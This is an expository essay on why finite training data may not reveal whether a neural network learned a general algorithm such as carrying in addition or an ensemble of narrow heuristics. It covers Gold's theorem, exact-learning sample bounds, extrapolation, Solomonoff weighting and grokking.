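# General algorithms and ensembles of heuristics: why large datasets may not identify what a network learned

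## General algorithms, heuristics and what data can show

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer compares the network's outputs on examples with the right answers and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors, so nobody writes down the steps the network uses to solve its task. Even if the trained network answers every question correctly, the people who trained it may not know whether it learned the general method for the task or many narrow rules that agree with that method on every case anyone has checked.

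### Three ways to add

Addition is a simple example of the problem. Suppose three systems each add two whole numbers from 000 to 999, so there are 1,000,000 possible questions, and we give each system 127 + 197.

One system carries, as children learn to do at school. It adds the last digits, 7 + 7 = 14, writes 4 and carries 1. Then 2 + 9 + 1 = 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1, and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 completes the answer, 324. It stores the hundred sums of single digits and an instruction to move left and repeat, which isn't specific to three-digit numbers.

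Another system has a table with an entry for each of the million pairs. It looks up row 127, column 197, and finds 324.

The last system combines rules, none of which could answer 127 + 197 alone. One rule applies when the first number is between 120 and 135 and the second is between 180 and 215, and it favours every answer from 300 to 350. A second rule applies when both numbers end in 7, and it favours answers that end in 4. Only 304, 314, 324, 334 and 344 fit both rules. A third rule uses remainders on division by 3. Because 127 leaves 1 and 197 leaves 2, the sum must be a multiple of 3, and 324 is the only one of the five that is. If each rule gives one vote to every answer it favours, 324 gets three votes and no other number gets more than two.

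Rules this coarse sometimes tie. The same range rule applies to 124 + 180, and the matching rules for last digit and remainder cannot separate 304 from 334. Narrower ranges prevent these ties. If the numbers from 0 to 999 are divided into bands of 15, with one range rule for each pair of bands, the range rule narrows the sum to 29 consecutive numbers. The last digit and the remainder on division by 3 then always identify exactly one of them. This system uses 4,489 range rules, 100 rules for last digits and 9 for remainders, and it is right on all million pairs.

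The carrying system uses a *general algorithm*, one finite procedure that gives the right answer on every valid input of any size. Each rule in the last system is a *heuristic*, a simple rule that helps on some inputs but is wrong or gives no output on others. Together the rules form an *ensemble of heuristics*, whose combined votes give the answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the equivalent phrase "bag of heuristics" for the mechanisms it reports inside several language models. The ensemble here is modelled on that paper's examples, such as a unit that favours all answers between 150 and 180.

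### Function, procedure and capacity

A *function*, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with its output. A *procedure* is the series of steps that produces the output from the input. On the million three-digit questions, the three systems compute the same function by three different procedures. They are *observationally equivalent* on that set, meaning that they give the same output for every input in it, so we can't distinguish them by their answers to those questions. Equivalence is always relative to a set of inputs, and two systems that are equivalent on three-digit sums can give different answers on longer ones.

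Philosophers and computer scientists argued over such cases before anyone trained a large language model. In the 2009 paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque imagined a person who cannot add, alone in a room with an instruction book, who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums. Book A is a stored table in which the person turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and so on until they reach the answer. Book B explains digit-by-digit addition in four short procedures. Levesque objected that Book A could not exist because it would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. A room that reliably returned the right sums would therefore have to contain something that deserves to be called addition.

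That argument depends on the size of the inputs, as Levesque grants, and it fails at three digits. How far it fails depends on the network's *capacity*, meaning how much it can store or compute. Capacity can be measured in parameters, bits, states, depth or steps, and bits are the natural measure for a table. Three-digit sums run from 0 to 1,998, so each answer takes 11 bits and the full table of a million sums takes 11 million. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much GPT-type networks can hold by training them on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can reproduce them only by storing them. They found about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate a network with some 3 million parameters can store every three-digit sum, and the main model that Nikankin and colleagues examined has 8 billion. The estimate is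 rough, since sums are not random strings and a network may store them more or less efficiently. But the table grows so fast with the number of digits that even a fairly large error would not change the trend. The four-digit table needs around 400 million parameters, and the six-digit table nearly 6 trillion.

So for short sums, size alone excludes none of the three adders.

### What a held-out test measures

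The usual check on a trained network is a held-out test. The trainer draws inputs at random from a fixed probability distribution, called the *training distribution*. In the simplest case, each of the million pairs is equally likely. The trainer uses some of the drawn pairs for training, then tests the network on others, drawn in the same way, that were not used in training.

This does catch a network that has merely stored its 800,000 training pairs, because it would fail on the remaining 200,000. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, describes a similar concern about the same task. GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, with both numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, and its developers searched the training data for the test sums in case the model had memorised them. Such a search can help rule out memorisation but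 not an ensemble of heuristics, which also gets sums right that were not in its training data.

What the held-out test estimates is an average. Write p(a, b) for the probability of drawing the pair a and b, and count 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error rate is then

error = Σ p(a, b) × wrong(a, b),

summed over all pairs. A pair that the trainer draws rarely adds little to this sum, and a pair that the trainer never draws adds nothing, however bad the network's answer to it.

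Suppose a network gets all of 1,000 test sums right. With 95% confidence, its error rate is below 0.3%, so it could still get almost 3,000 of the million pairs wrong. Those errors could be systematic. For example, the network could fail on every sum whose second number is 000 and on no others. That would be 1,000 pairs, an error rate of 0.1%, and a test of 1,000 sums would include none of them about 37% of the time. A larger test would probably find the fault. But if the trainer's method of drawing pairs never produces 000, no test drawn by that method will find it, however large.

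D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the held-out test as a kind of contract covering aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. They call a training set-up underspecified when it could return many different networks that do about equally well on that test. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, they found that such networks could behave quite differently on specially designed inputs, even when their training runs differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes the chance choices in training). György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, contrast this average standard with *exact learning*, which requires the right answer on every valid input. Good average performance may be all one can ask for in image recognition,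 but exact learning at least makes sense for addition, because every pair of numbers has a correct sum.

### Two things the data may leave open

*Identification* means using the available evidence to rule out every candidate but one. Data can be insufficient for this in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The data may leave the function unknown on inputs nobody has tried, in which case testing a new input can help. For example, the sum 1127 + 1197 can distinguish the carrying system from both the table and the ensemble. The carrying system handles one more column and returns 2324. The table has no row for this sum. In the ensemble, the rules for last digits and remainders still work if the system can read longer numbers, and they correctly favour answers that end in 4 and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. But no range rule covers numbers above 999, so 2324 ties with 14, 44, 74 and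 every thirtieth number after that.

The same thing happens with trained networks. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) report networks that sorted lists of the training length perfectly. Only some of these networks could also sort longer lists, depending on their starting parameters.

A right answer to the four-digit question would prove less than a wrong one, because it would rule out a three-digit table but not a four-digit one. Someone with enough storage could always build a table for numbers one digit longer. Each extra digit multiplies the entries by a hundred, whereas Levesque's Book B needs perhaps one more page to handle numbers of any length. This is why Levesque is willing to say that a person who has learned Book B can add, even though the book strictly covers only lists of twenty ten-digit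 numbers.

The other gap remains even when the function is known everywhere. Levesque's Book D adds in blocks of two digits, using a memorised table of 10,000 sums where Book B needs 100. For 127 + 197, it adds 27 + 97 = 124, writes 24 and carries 1, then adds 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the answer is 324 again. Both methods are general algorithms, and because both are correct, they give the same answer to every sum of any length. Searching for an input on which they differ is therefore pointless. Someone who saw the scrap paper could tell the methods apart, but only by using evidence from inside the procedure.

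He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two small networks that are an exact case of this and measured what it takes to tell them apart. One contains feedback loops, and the other is a simple chain in which signals only move forward. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the two behave identically, including the probabilities of their random errors, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

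Whether two methods differ only in procedure or also in function can depend solely on the stated set of inputs. The table and the carrying system differ only in procedure over three-digit sums, but over all whole numbers they also differ in function, and the difference will eventually appear as a missing or wrong answer. No such difference ever appears between Books B and D, so the choice between them matters for explaining how the sums are produced but not for getting correct sums.

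### Three positions

György and colleagues hold that more data of the same kind does not reliably show what a network has learned. Two rules that differ only on inputs absent from the training examples fit those examples equally well, so the examples give no reason to pick the right one.

The usual reply is that what a network learns depends on the training process as well as the examples, because training reaches some solutions far more often than others that fit the data equally well. On this view, training tends towards compact solutions, and carrying is much more compact than a table of a million entries or a list of several thousand rules.

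Others doubt that the contrast between general algorithms and heuristics is sharp or important. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 essay, proposes that simple local rules, combined from layer to layer, are a useful model of everything a network computes. It suggests that more of these rules, and better ways of combining them, may be enough to produce far more powerful systems. On this view, carrying would also be a set of small rules, combined unusually well.

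## The argument that more data cannot settle what was learned

The claim that more data of the same kind may not show what a network learned rests on a short argument. A smaller ensemble of heuristics than the one with thousands of range rules makes it easier to follow. This ensemble adds each column of digits separately, then uses a few rules to decide whether the column needs an extra 1 from a carry:

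- Rule 1 adds 1 if the column immediately to the right sums to 10 or more.
- Rule 2 adds 1 if the column immediately to the right sums to exactly 9 and the one beyond it sums to 10 or more.
- Rule 3 adds 1 if the two columns immediately to the right each sum to exactly 9 and the one beyond them sums to 10 or more.

The list continues in the same way, because a column that sums to 9 passes on any carry it receives. The k-rule adder has only the first k rules.

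For 165 + 237, the last column gives 5 + 7 = 12, so the adder writes 2. The middle column gives 6 + 3 = 9, and rule 1 adds 1, making 10, so the adder writes 0. The left column gives 1 + 2 = 3. Rule 1 does not apply there because the middle column sums only to 9, but rule 2 adds 1, and the answer is 402. The one-rule adder would return 302. Three rules are enough for every sum of two three-digit numbers, but for any number of rules, some longer sum needs one more. For example, the ten-rule adder returns 0 for 99,999,999,999 + 1.

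### The argument in steps

1. Any dataset that someone can collect is finite, so at least one sum in it has a carry that travels as far as any other.
2. Let k be the number of rules this sum needs. The k-rule adder gets every sum in the dataset right.
3. The k-rule adder gets infinitely many other sums wrong, namely those in which a carry travels further.
4. The carrying method also gets every sum in the dataset right.
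5. The dataset therefore fits both, and cannot show which of them a network has learned.
6. Adding more sums produces another finite dataset, so steps 1 to 5 apply again, perhaps with a larger k.

Something like step 2 holds for any task, because a table of the training answers always fits the training data. The k-rule adder is more worrying than the table because it also gets nearly all new sums right. The ten-rule adder makes a mistake about once in 2.2 billion sums when adding random pairs of 20-digit numbers (allowing leading zeros).

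### For every dataset, some ensemble

These steps show only that for every finite dataset, some k-rule adder fits it; no single k-rule adder fits them all. The ten-rule adder, for example, fits many datasets, but neither it nor any adder with fewer rules fits a dataset that includes 99,999,999,999 + 1 = 100,000,000,000.

Data can settle which function a network computes if something limits the network's capacity in advance. Suppose a learner, meaning any method that turns data into a program, can only produce programs of at most B bits. There are fewer than 2<sup>B+1</sup> of these. Each one that does not compute addition gets at least one sum wrong, so a dataset that includes one such sum for each faulty program would rule them all out. So for every B, some finite dataset, though perhaps an extremely large one, guarantees that any program of at most B bits that fits it adds correctly.

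That guarantee no longer holds if capacity grows along with the data, and developers usually enlarge their models and datasets together. A dataset that excludes every faulty program of B bits may still allow a faulty program of 2B bits. With the carry rules, each extra rule makes errors roughly ten times rarer, so fitting a random dataset ten times as large typically takes only one more rule. Real networks also have spare capacity, since networks of ordinary size can fit large sets of images with randomly assigned labels. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that experiments on finite machines face the same difficulty when nothing limits the number of states.

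All of this concerns which function a network learned, not the procedure it uses to compute that function. A program that writes out the next carry rule whenever a sum needs it never runs out of rules, so it is also a general algorithm. Chip designers use a version of it called carry-lookahead. It gives the same answer as the schoolbook method on every sum, just as Levesque's Books B and D agree with each other, so no dataset can distinguish the two methods.

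### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked what a learner could achieve if the examples never ran out. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the work that followed. In Gold's model, the learner is an algorithm that tries to learn a total computable function f, which is a function on the whole numbers that some program computes, halting on every input. The learner receives f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and after each value it outputs a program as its hypothesis. It *identifies f in the limit* if, from some point on, it always outputs the same program and that program computes f. It identifies a class of functions if it does this for every function in the class.

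These conditions favor the learner because every input eventually appears, every value is correct, and the learner's time and memory are unlimited.

Schubert (1974) pairs two of Gold's main results. The positive result is that if a program can list a class of total computable functions, some learner identifies the whole class. The learner works down the list and outputs the first entry that agrees with all the values so far. Each wrong entry ahead of the right one eventually disagrees with some value, and the learner drops it for good. *Strong Separation of Learning Classes* gives polynomials with whole-number coefficients as an example of an identifiable class.

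The negative result is that no learner identifies the class of all total computable functions. (In cognitive science "Gold's theorem" usually means a different result from the same paper, about learning a language without negative information, which Johnson (2004) discusses.)

For any learner, the proof in the survey constructs a function that the learner fails to learn. We start by feeding the learner zeros. After each zero, we run the program it outputs on the next input, whose value is still undecided. Some of these programs may never halt, so we run them all side by side, a few steps at a time, until one returns a value. Suppose the program output after the fifth zero returns y for the sixth input. We then define the function to be 0 on the first five inputs and y + 1 on the sixth, which makes the learner's hypothesis wrong. Then we go back to feeding zeros and repeat.

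If every search succeeds, the result is a total function, and it is computable because the recipe just given is a program for it. The learner outputs wrong hypotheses infinitely often as it sees this function's values. If some search never succeeds, the learner fails on the function that continues with zeros forever. That function is also computable, but from that stage on, every program the learner outputs fails to return a value for the next input, so none of them is correct. In both cases, the learner would fail even under a looser standard that allowed it to switch forever between different correct programs.

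For every learner, the proof of Gold's theorem uses the learner's behaviour to construct a function it cannot identify. But no single function is impossible for all learners to identify. For example, a "learner" that ignores its data and always outputs a correct program for addition identifies addition. Gold's theorem therefore implies nothing about whether a particular network will learn addition, or any other single task.

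The argument does apply to any method meant to learn every computable function. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, point out that the impossibility remains even when the learner can choose which inputs to ask about. They conclude that training on input-output pairs, or on rewards for correct outputs without a helpful curriculum, cannot in general identify every computable function. That is correct, but few people need a method that can. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, prove that identification becomes possible if the functions have a known limit on running time, or if the learner observes the steps of the computation.

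A less famous theorem in the survey, due to Lindner, is closer to the step-by-step argument. It concerns learners that commit to a program once they output it twice in a row, and can never change it afterwards. No such learner can learn a class containing a function f if, however many values of f it has seen, another function in the class agrees with all of them. Addition and the k-rule adders form such a class. When the learner commits to addition, it has seen only finitely many sums, and some k-rule adder fits them all. The learner would therefore also have committed to addition if the sums had come from that adder.

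However, a learner that does not have to commit to a final answer can identify the same class in the limit. It outputs the carrying method until some sum contradicts it, and only then switches to the k-rule adders. If the data come from true addition, this learner is right from the first example onwards, although no finite dataset proves it right. It chooses among the candidates that fit the data using an order of preference that does not come from the data.

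### Average loss and worst-case loss

Gold's learner eventually sees every input, but networks train on a finite sample. György and colleagues ask how large a random sample a learner needs to reliably find exactly the right function.

If a wrong answer counts 1 and a right answer 0, the average loss is the error rate, which a held-out test estimates. The goal of exact learning is instead a low worst-case loss, the largest loss on any single valid input, which is 1 if even one answer is wrong. On 20-digit numbers, the ten-rule adder has an average loss of 0.00000000045 and a worst-case loss of 1. György and colleagues also show that the worst-case loss equals the highest average loss over all possible input distributions, so learning a function exactly is the same as passing every out-of-distribution test on it.

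Their Proposition 3.1 shows that identifying a function exactly can take far more examples than reaching a low average loss. The inputs are strings of d bits, and every string is equally likely. One candidate function always outputs 0, and the other outputs 1 on the string of all zeros and 0 on everything else. The two functions give identical labels on any sample that lacks the all-zero string. With d = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> strings, so a sample of any practical size will almost certainly miss it, and no learner can reliably tell which function produced the labels. Getting the average loss below 1/d takes far fewer examples, and the number grows roughly as d<sup>2</sup>. The two functions are this hard to distinguish even though the training distribution covers every possible input.

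Theorem 3.2 generalises this to any set of candidates and any training distribution. Suppose two candidates disagree on a random input with probability p. Given fewer than 1/(2p) examples, any learner will fail to identify at least one particular candidate of the two with probability at least 1/4. When there are more than two candidates, the bound comes from the pair that disagrees least often.

The probability that none of n independent examples falls where the candidates disagree is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is at least 1 − np and therefore more than 1/2 when n is below 1/(2p). When none does, the training data are the same under both candidates, so the learner returns the same function in both cases and must be wrong in at least one. The two probabilities of failure therefore add up to more than 1/2, so at least one is above 1/4.

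György and colleagues state the theorem for functions with yes-or-no answers, but the proof doesn't depend on this, so the theorem also applies to sums. For the carrying method and the ten-rule adder on random 20-digit numbers, p is 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, so no learner can reliably identify which of the two produced the examples with fewer than about 1.1 billion of them. More data eventually distinguishes these two candidates because they are fixed. Ten billion random sums would have about a 99% chance of including at least one on which they differ. But an eleven-rule adder would probably fit nearly all of those sums, and a twelve-rule adder would very likely fit every one.

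### "At least" against "greater than"

In Proposition 3.1, one of the two labels almost never appears, which may make the example seem contrived. György and colleagues give a second example without this imbalance. Each input is a pair of binary numbers. One rule outputs yes if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other only if it is larger. Both rules output yes for about half of all pairs. Both are also linear, meaning they multiply each bit by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold.

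The rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal. For 50-bit numbers drawn uniformly, the right number matches the left with probability 2<sup>-50</sup>, about one in 1.1 quadrillion. The bound is then

1 / (2 × 2<sup>-50</sup>) = 2<sup>49</sup>,

or about 563 trillion examples. At a million examples a second, a learner would need almost 18 years to see that many. A held-out test would be little help in the meantime, because a test of a billion random pairs has less than one chance in a million of including two equal numbers. A single pair of equal numbers would decide the matter, so a few well-chosen examples can do more than trillions of random ones.

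Both rules are short, complete procedures that work for numbers of any size, and they differ only in how they treat a tie. Neither is an ensemble of heuristics, so a learner biased toward general algorithms over such ensembles would still need some other basis for picking the right rule.

### When the bound applies to a particular function

The theorem guarantees that a learner will fail on one of two candidates, but it doesn't specify which. A learner might always get "at least" right and fail only on "greater than", which wouldn't matter if "at least" is the function people want.

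György and colleagues rule this out for learners with certain symmetries. A learner has label symmetry if swapping yes and no throughout its training data swaps yes and no in its answers. It has variable symmetry if reordering the input bits in the same way in every example produces the same learned function, except that it reads the bits in the new order. Plain feed-forward networks trained by the usual gradient methods have both symmetries, provided the random starting weights of the last layer are as likely to be positive as negative.

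Swapping the two numbers in the question "is the left number at least as large as the right?" gives "is the right number at least as large as the left?" If yes and no are swapped too, the answer is yes exactly when the left number is greater. The two swaps together turn the "at least" rule into the "greater than" rule, so a network with both symmetries must fail equally often on each. By the theorem, at least one of these failure probabilities is 1/4 or more, so both are. Such a network will therefore fail to learn "at least" with probability at least 1/4 if it has fewer than 2<sup>49</sup> random examples of 50-bit numbers.

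Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not have variable symmetry, but according to György and colleagues a similar result holds because transformers treat no input symbol as special. Exchanging the symbols 0 and 1 throughout the data reverses which of two numbers is larger, and exchanging yes and no then turns "at least" into "greater than", as before. The result requires a network that starts with no preference between the symbols. It does not cover a model that is trained on ordinary text and then on comparisons, because that model no longer treats 0 and 1 as interchangeable when the second training begins.

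### Noisy data from a limited range

In all these results the answers in the training data are exactly right. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider noisy measurements instead, with inputs from a limited range that they call the training window. Two processes produce almost the same values inside the window and may differ by any amount outside it. Write ε for the typical gap between them inside the window (the root-mean-square difference), σ for the standard deviation of the noise and n for the number of measurements. Any method of deciding which process produced the data is then right, for at least one of the two, with probability no higher than

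Φ(√n × ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This covers training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation, in which the modeller holds out each part of the data in turn to compare candidates.

The formula has a geometric meaning. Each process predicts a list of n values, which is a point in n-dimensional space, and the two points lie about √n × ε apart. Noise moves the observed list away from the true point. The best decision is to choose the point nearer to the observed list, which fails when noise moves the list more than halfway towards the wrong point.

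With 200 measurements, noise of 0.5 and a gap of 0.071, the points are about 1.0 apart. Half that distance is 0.5, or one standard deviation of the noise, so the decision is right at most 84.2% of the time. Four times as many measurements would raise the limit to about 98%. More data therefore separates a fixed pair of processes, but for 800 measurements there is another pair, with half the gap, that has the same 84.2% limit.

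Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative when there is little noise, and correct sums have none. Some of their experiments suggest that the difficulty remains in practice. They used the sine function and a ninth-degree polynomial that follows it closely between −π and π. The two differ by about 0.007 at π, but by about 12 at 2π. In 300 trials with data from the sine, they used cross-validation to choose among a representation built from sines and cosines, polynomials of degree seven and nine, and the raw input. It selected the sines and cosines 81.3% of the time and a polynomial in the other 56 trials. Validation on points just outside that interval selected the sines and cosines every time.

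The same paper compares two copies of a small network trained on the sine function. One received the raw input x, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% inside the window. Outside it, the error was 155.9% for the network given x and 0.3% for the network given sin x and cos x. The second network's success is not surprising, because supplying sin x nearly supplies the answer, but the errors inside the window did not show that the two networks would differ outside it.

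### Are these only worst cases?

The objection that these results describe worst cases, which real tasks and training methods may avoid, is partly right. Gold's theorem covers every learner that a computer can run, Theorem 3.2 covers every learner without exception, and the bound for noisy data covers every way of choosing between the two processes. But each shows only that a learner fails on some function out of several, which may not be the one we care about. The symmetry result applies to a particular function, but only for learners that have no built-in preference between it and its mirror image.

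A learner can avoid this problem by having a preference, but only if it is the right one. When gradient descent trains a linear rule on comparisons with the usual loss, the rule gradually approaches the maximum-margin rule, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. György and colleagues found that this preference works badly here. Even when they drew examples only from the inputs nearest the boundary, the number needed to get every comparison right grew exponentially with the number of bits. They also cite a case in which a transformer began with weights that solved a logic problem exactly, and training on examples of that problem could make the solution inexact.

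It is reasonable to ignore an error that appears once in a quadrillion inputs as long as the inputs keep coming from the training distribution, but people do not choose numbers uniformly at random. Software that checks whether a payment covers a bill will often compare two equal amounts, and someone testing an adding machine is quite likely to try a row of nines plus one. György and colleagues allow that developers who keep adding data wherever a benchmark reveals a failure may eventually collect the examples that matter. Those additions would help because someone had looked for the failures rather than drawing a larger sample in the same way.

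## The reply that training favours the compact procedure

Many programs fit any finite set of sums, but a learner that prefers some programs to others can still be right about addition from the start, for example if it tries carrying first. People who expect networks to learn general algorithms think that training also has preferences, and that it favours compact programs.

### Weighting programs by length

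Ray Solomonoff formalised this idea in the 1960s. In a programming language where no program is the beginning of another, each program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2<sup>-ℓ</sup>. The learner discards every program that contradicts the data, then scores each possible next answer by the total weight of the remaining programs that produce it.

Suppose the carrying method takes 1,000 bits, and a program that carries correctly but drops any carry after ten columns takes 1,020, because the exception needs another 20 bits. The carrying method then has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the weight of the other program. Sums that fit both programs don't change this ratio, so the carrying method remains favoured even if the data contain no other sums. Programs with later cut-offs also fit, but larger cut-offs generally take more bits to write down, and all these programs together have only a small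 fraction of the carrying method's weight.

On any sequence of data, the total loss of Solomonoff's method exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the length of that predictor's program. This doesn't conflict with Gold's theorem, because the theorem covers only learners that a computer can run, and no computer can run Solomonoff's method. Even approximations to it take exponential time.

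Many researchers at AI companies suspect that deep learning is a feasible version of the same search. Their hypothesis is that gradient descent (the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss) tends to end at simple programs built from small reusable steps, although it never lists any programs. One argument for this is that the same networks that memorise randomly labelled images do well on new images when trained in the same way on the true labels. Capacity can't explain the difference, because the networks could have memorised the training images in both cases. The hypothesis can explain it, because a fairly short program fits the true labels but only something like a table fits the random ones.

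Supporters of this reply admit that it is not yet a precise theory. Nobody has settled what counts as a program when the parameters vary continuously, or how gradient descent could find short programs without an exhaustive search.

### What counting excludes

One argument that a network computes its answers rather than storing them needs no assumptions about training. Levesque's table for sums of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries. Each answer takes about 38 bits, so a network with a trillion parameters, at 3.6 bits each, could store around 10<sup>11</sup> entries. The chance that a random list is among them is about 10<sup>-189</sup>. A network of feasible size that reliably sums such lists must therefore compute the answers.

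Levesque goes further and argues that anything that computes these sums must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He is willing to call the procedure addition, however roundabout it is, if it works for any list or would after a trivial change.

But ensembles of heuristics can also break numbers into parts, and they can be far smaller than tables. The ensemble of range, last-digit and remainder rules for three-digit sums had 4,598 rules, while the table had a million entries. The carry rules are smaller still. A system that adds the twenty numbers one at a time with the k-rule adder needs only the hundred sums of single digits and k carry rules. With five rules, it gets roughly one random list in 2,000 wrong, and a test of 1,000 lists would show no errors about 60% of the time. With eleven rules, it gets all 10<sup>200</sup> lists right, because no carry in these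 sums travels far enough to need a twelfth.

The eleven-rule system still fails on longer numbers. Levesque might say that it can add, since anyone who understood it could quickly write the twelfth rule. But nobody would write that rule for a trained network, so its users would get wrong answers. Counting shows that the network isn't a table, but doesn't show whether it carries digits or uses eleven rules.

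### Grokking

Researchers have to train networks and examine them to learn which of the remaining solutions training reaches. The best-studied task is addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37. The inputs run from 0 to 112, so there are 12,769 pairs.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. They kept training it on the same data, and after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported such delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it *grokking*.

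Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as a position on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles, and a full turn takes care of the remainder. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The steps are:

1. Represent a and b by the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine.
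3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the results for each c, and output the c with the highest total.

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50 and the answer 37, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines are 1 and, with equal weights, their total is 5. For the wrong answer 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. A single frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but some wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. With five frequencies, a wrong answer that scores well at one usually scores badly at others.

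To follow the change, Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies from the network's outputs at different epochs and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network was memorising and did not depend on them. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it depended on them increasingly, although the ordinary training and test losses both stayed flat. The test loss fell only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised solution disappeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicates the result, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which spoils the general algorithm's answers until training removes it.

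A flat training loss is therefore a poor guide to what a network is learning. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured this with 20 small networks trained on addition modulo 31. During a stretch of training that they fixed in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8% and the networks still answered every training pair correctly, while their accuracy on the other pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

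### Why weight decay removes the memorised solution

Since both solutions get every training pair right, something other than accuracy must favour the trigonometric one. In these experiments the main candidate is *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. It acts much like a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters:

total loss = average loss on the examples + (α/2) × sum of squared parameters,

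where α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is usually the *cross-entropy* loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. It keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which takes larger parameters, so the two terms pull in opposite directions.

A circuit is a part of a network that produces a given behaviour, as experimenters can show by intervening on it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters. Suppose the memorising circuit needs parameters whose squares total 400 to reach a given level of confidence, and the trigonometric circuit needs only 100. Switching to the trigonometric circuit leaves the loss on the examples unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. Grokking follows if the efficient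 circuit also takes longer to form, so that the network memorises first.

Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to store almost every new example, so it needs larger parameters to reach the same confidence, whereas a circuit that already gets the new examples right needs no change. Varma and colleagues conclude that there is a critical dataset size above which the general solution becomes more efficient than memorising.

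They tested the premise by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on datasets large enough that the networks learned almost purely the trigonometric solution. As the dataset grew, the first group needed larger parameters to reach a given confidence, while the second group needed parameters of about the same size.

The theory also predicted an effect nobody had reported, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a subset of the input pairs. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. As predicted, the collapse set in sharply at a particular dataset size, and that size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also looked for networks that would end up with a mixture of the two solutions when trained near the critical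 size. At least 6 of 200 runs did, including one with 83% test accuracy.

These results weaken the argument that more data of the same kind cannot help. Extra pairs that both solutions get right do not rule out the memorising solution, but they make it less efficient. However, the results support the reply only when there is enough data, because training did not favour the compact procedure otherwise.

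Weight decay is probably not the whole explanation. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (methods that discourage complicated solutions), but other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues call their account incomplete for this reason, and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. *Omnigrok* (2022) offers some support for this, as transformers trained on the same task with very weak decay generalised sooner than the strength of the decay would suggest. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan list four other proposed explanations of grokking, including slow changes in the overall size of the parameters.

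A more serious problem for the choice between carrying and an ensemble of heuristics is that Varma and colleagues assume there are no circuits between the memorising and general ones, which is where ensembles of heuristics fall. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it gets nearly every new example wrong until it stores it. The ten-rule adder gets only about one random 20-digit sum in 2.2 billion wrong, so it hardly ever needs to change, and more data doesn't make it less efficient. Modular addition cannot reveal this problem because it has only 12,769 inputs and no longer ones on which a nearly right solution could fail.

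### The shortest network that fits

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, study what would happen if training returned the simplest network that fits the data. They take the simplest network to be the one with the smallest *description length*, the number of bits needed to write it down. In their main example, the data are n random numbers between 1 and N, each labelled prime or not prime. They prove that the simplest network that fits these labels misclassifies a new random number with probability of order (ln N)/n, even though nobody has built a test for primes into it.

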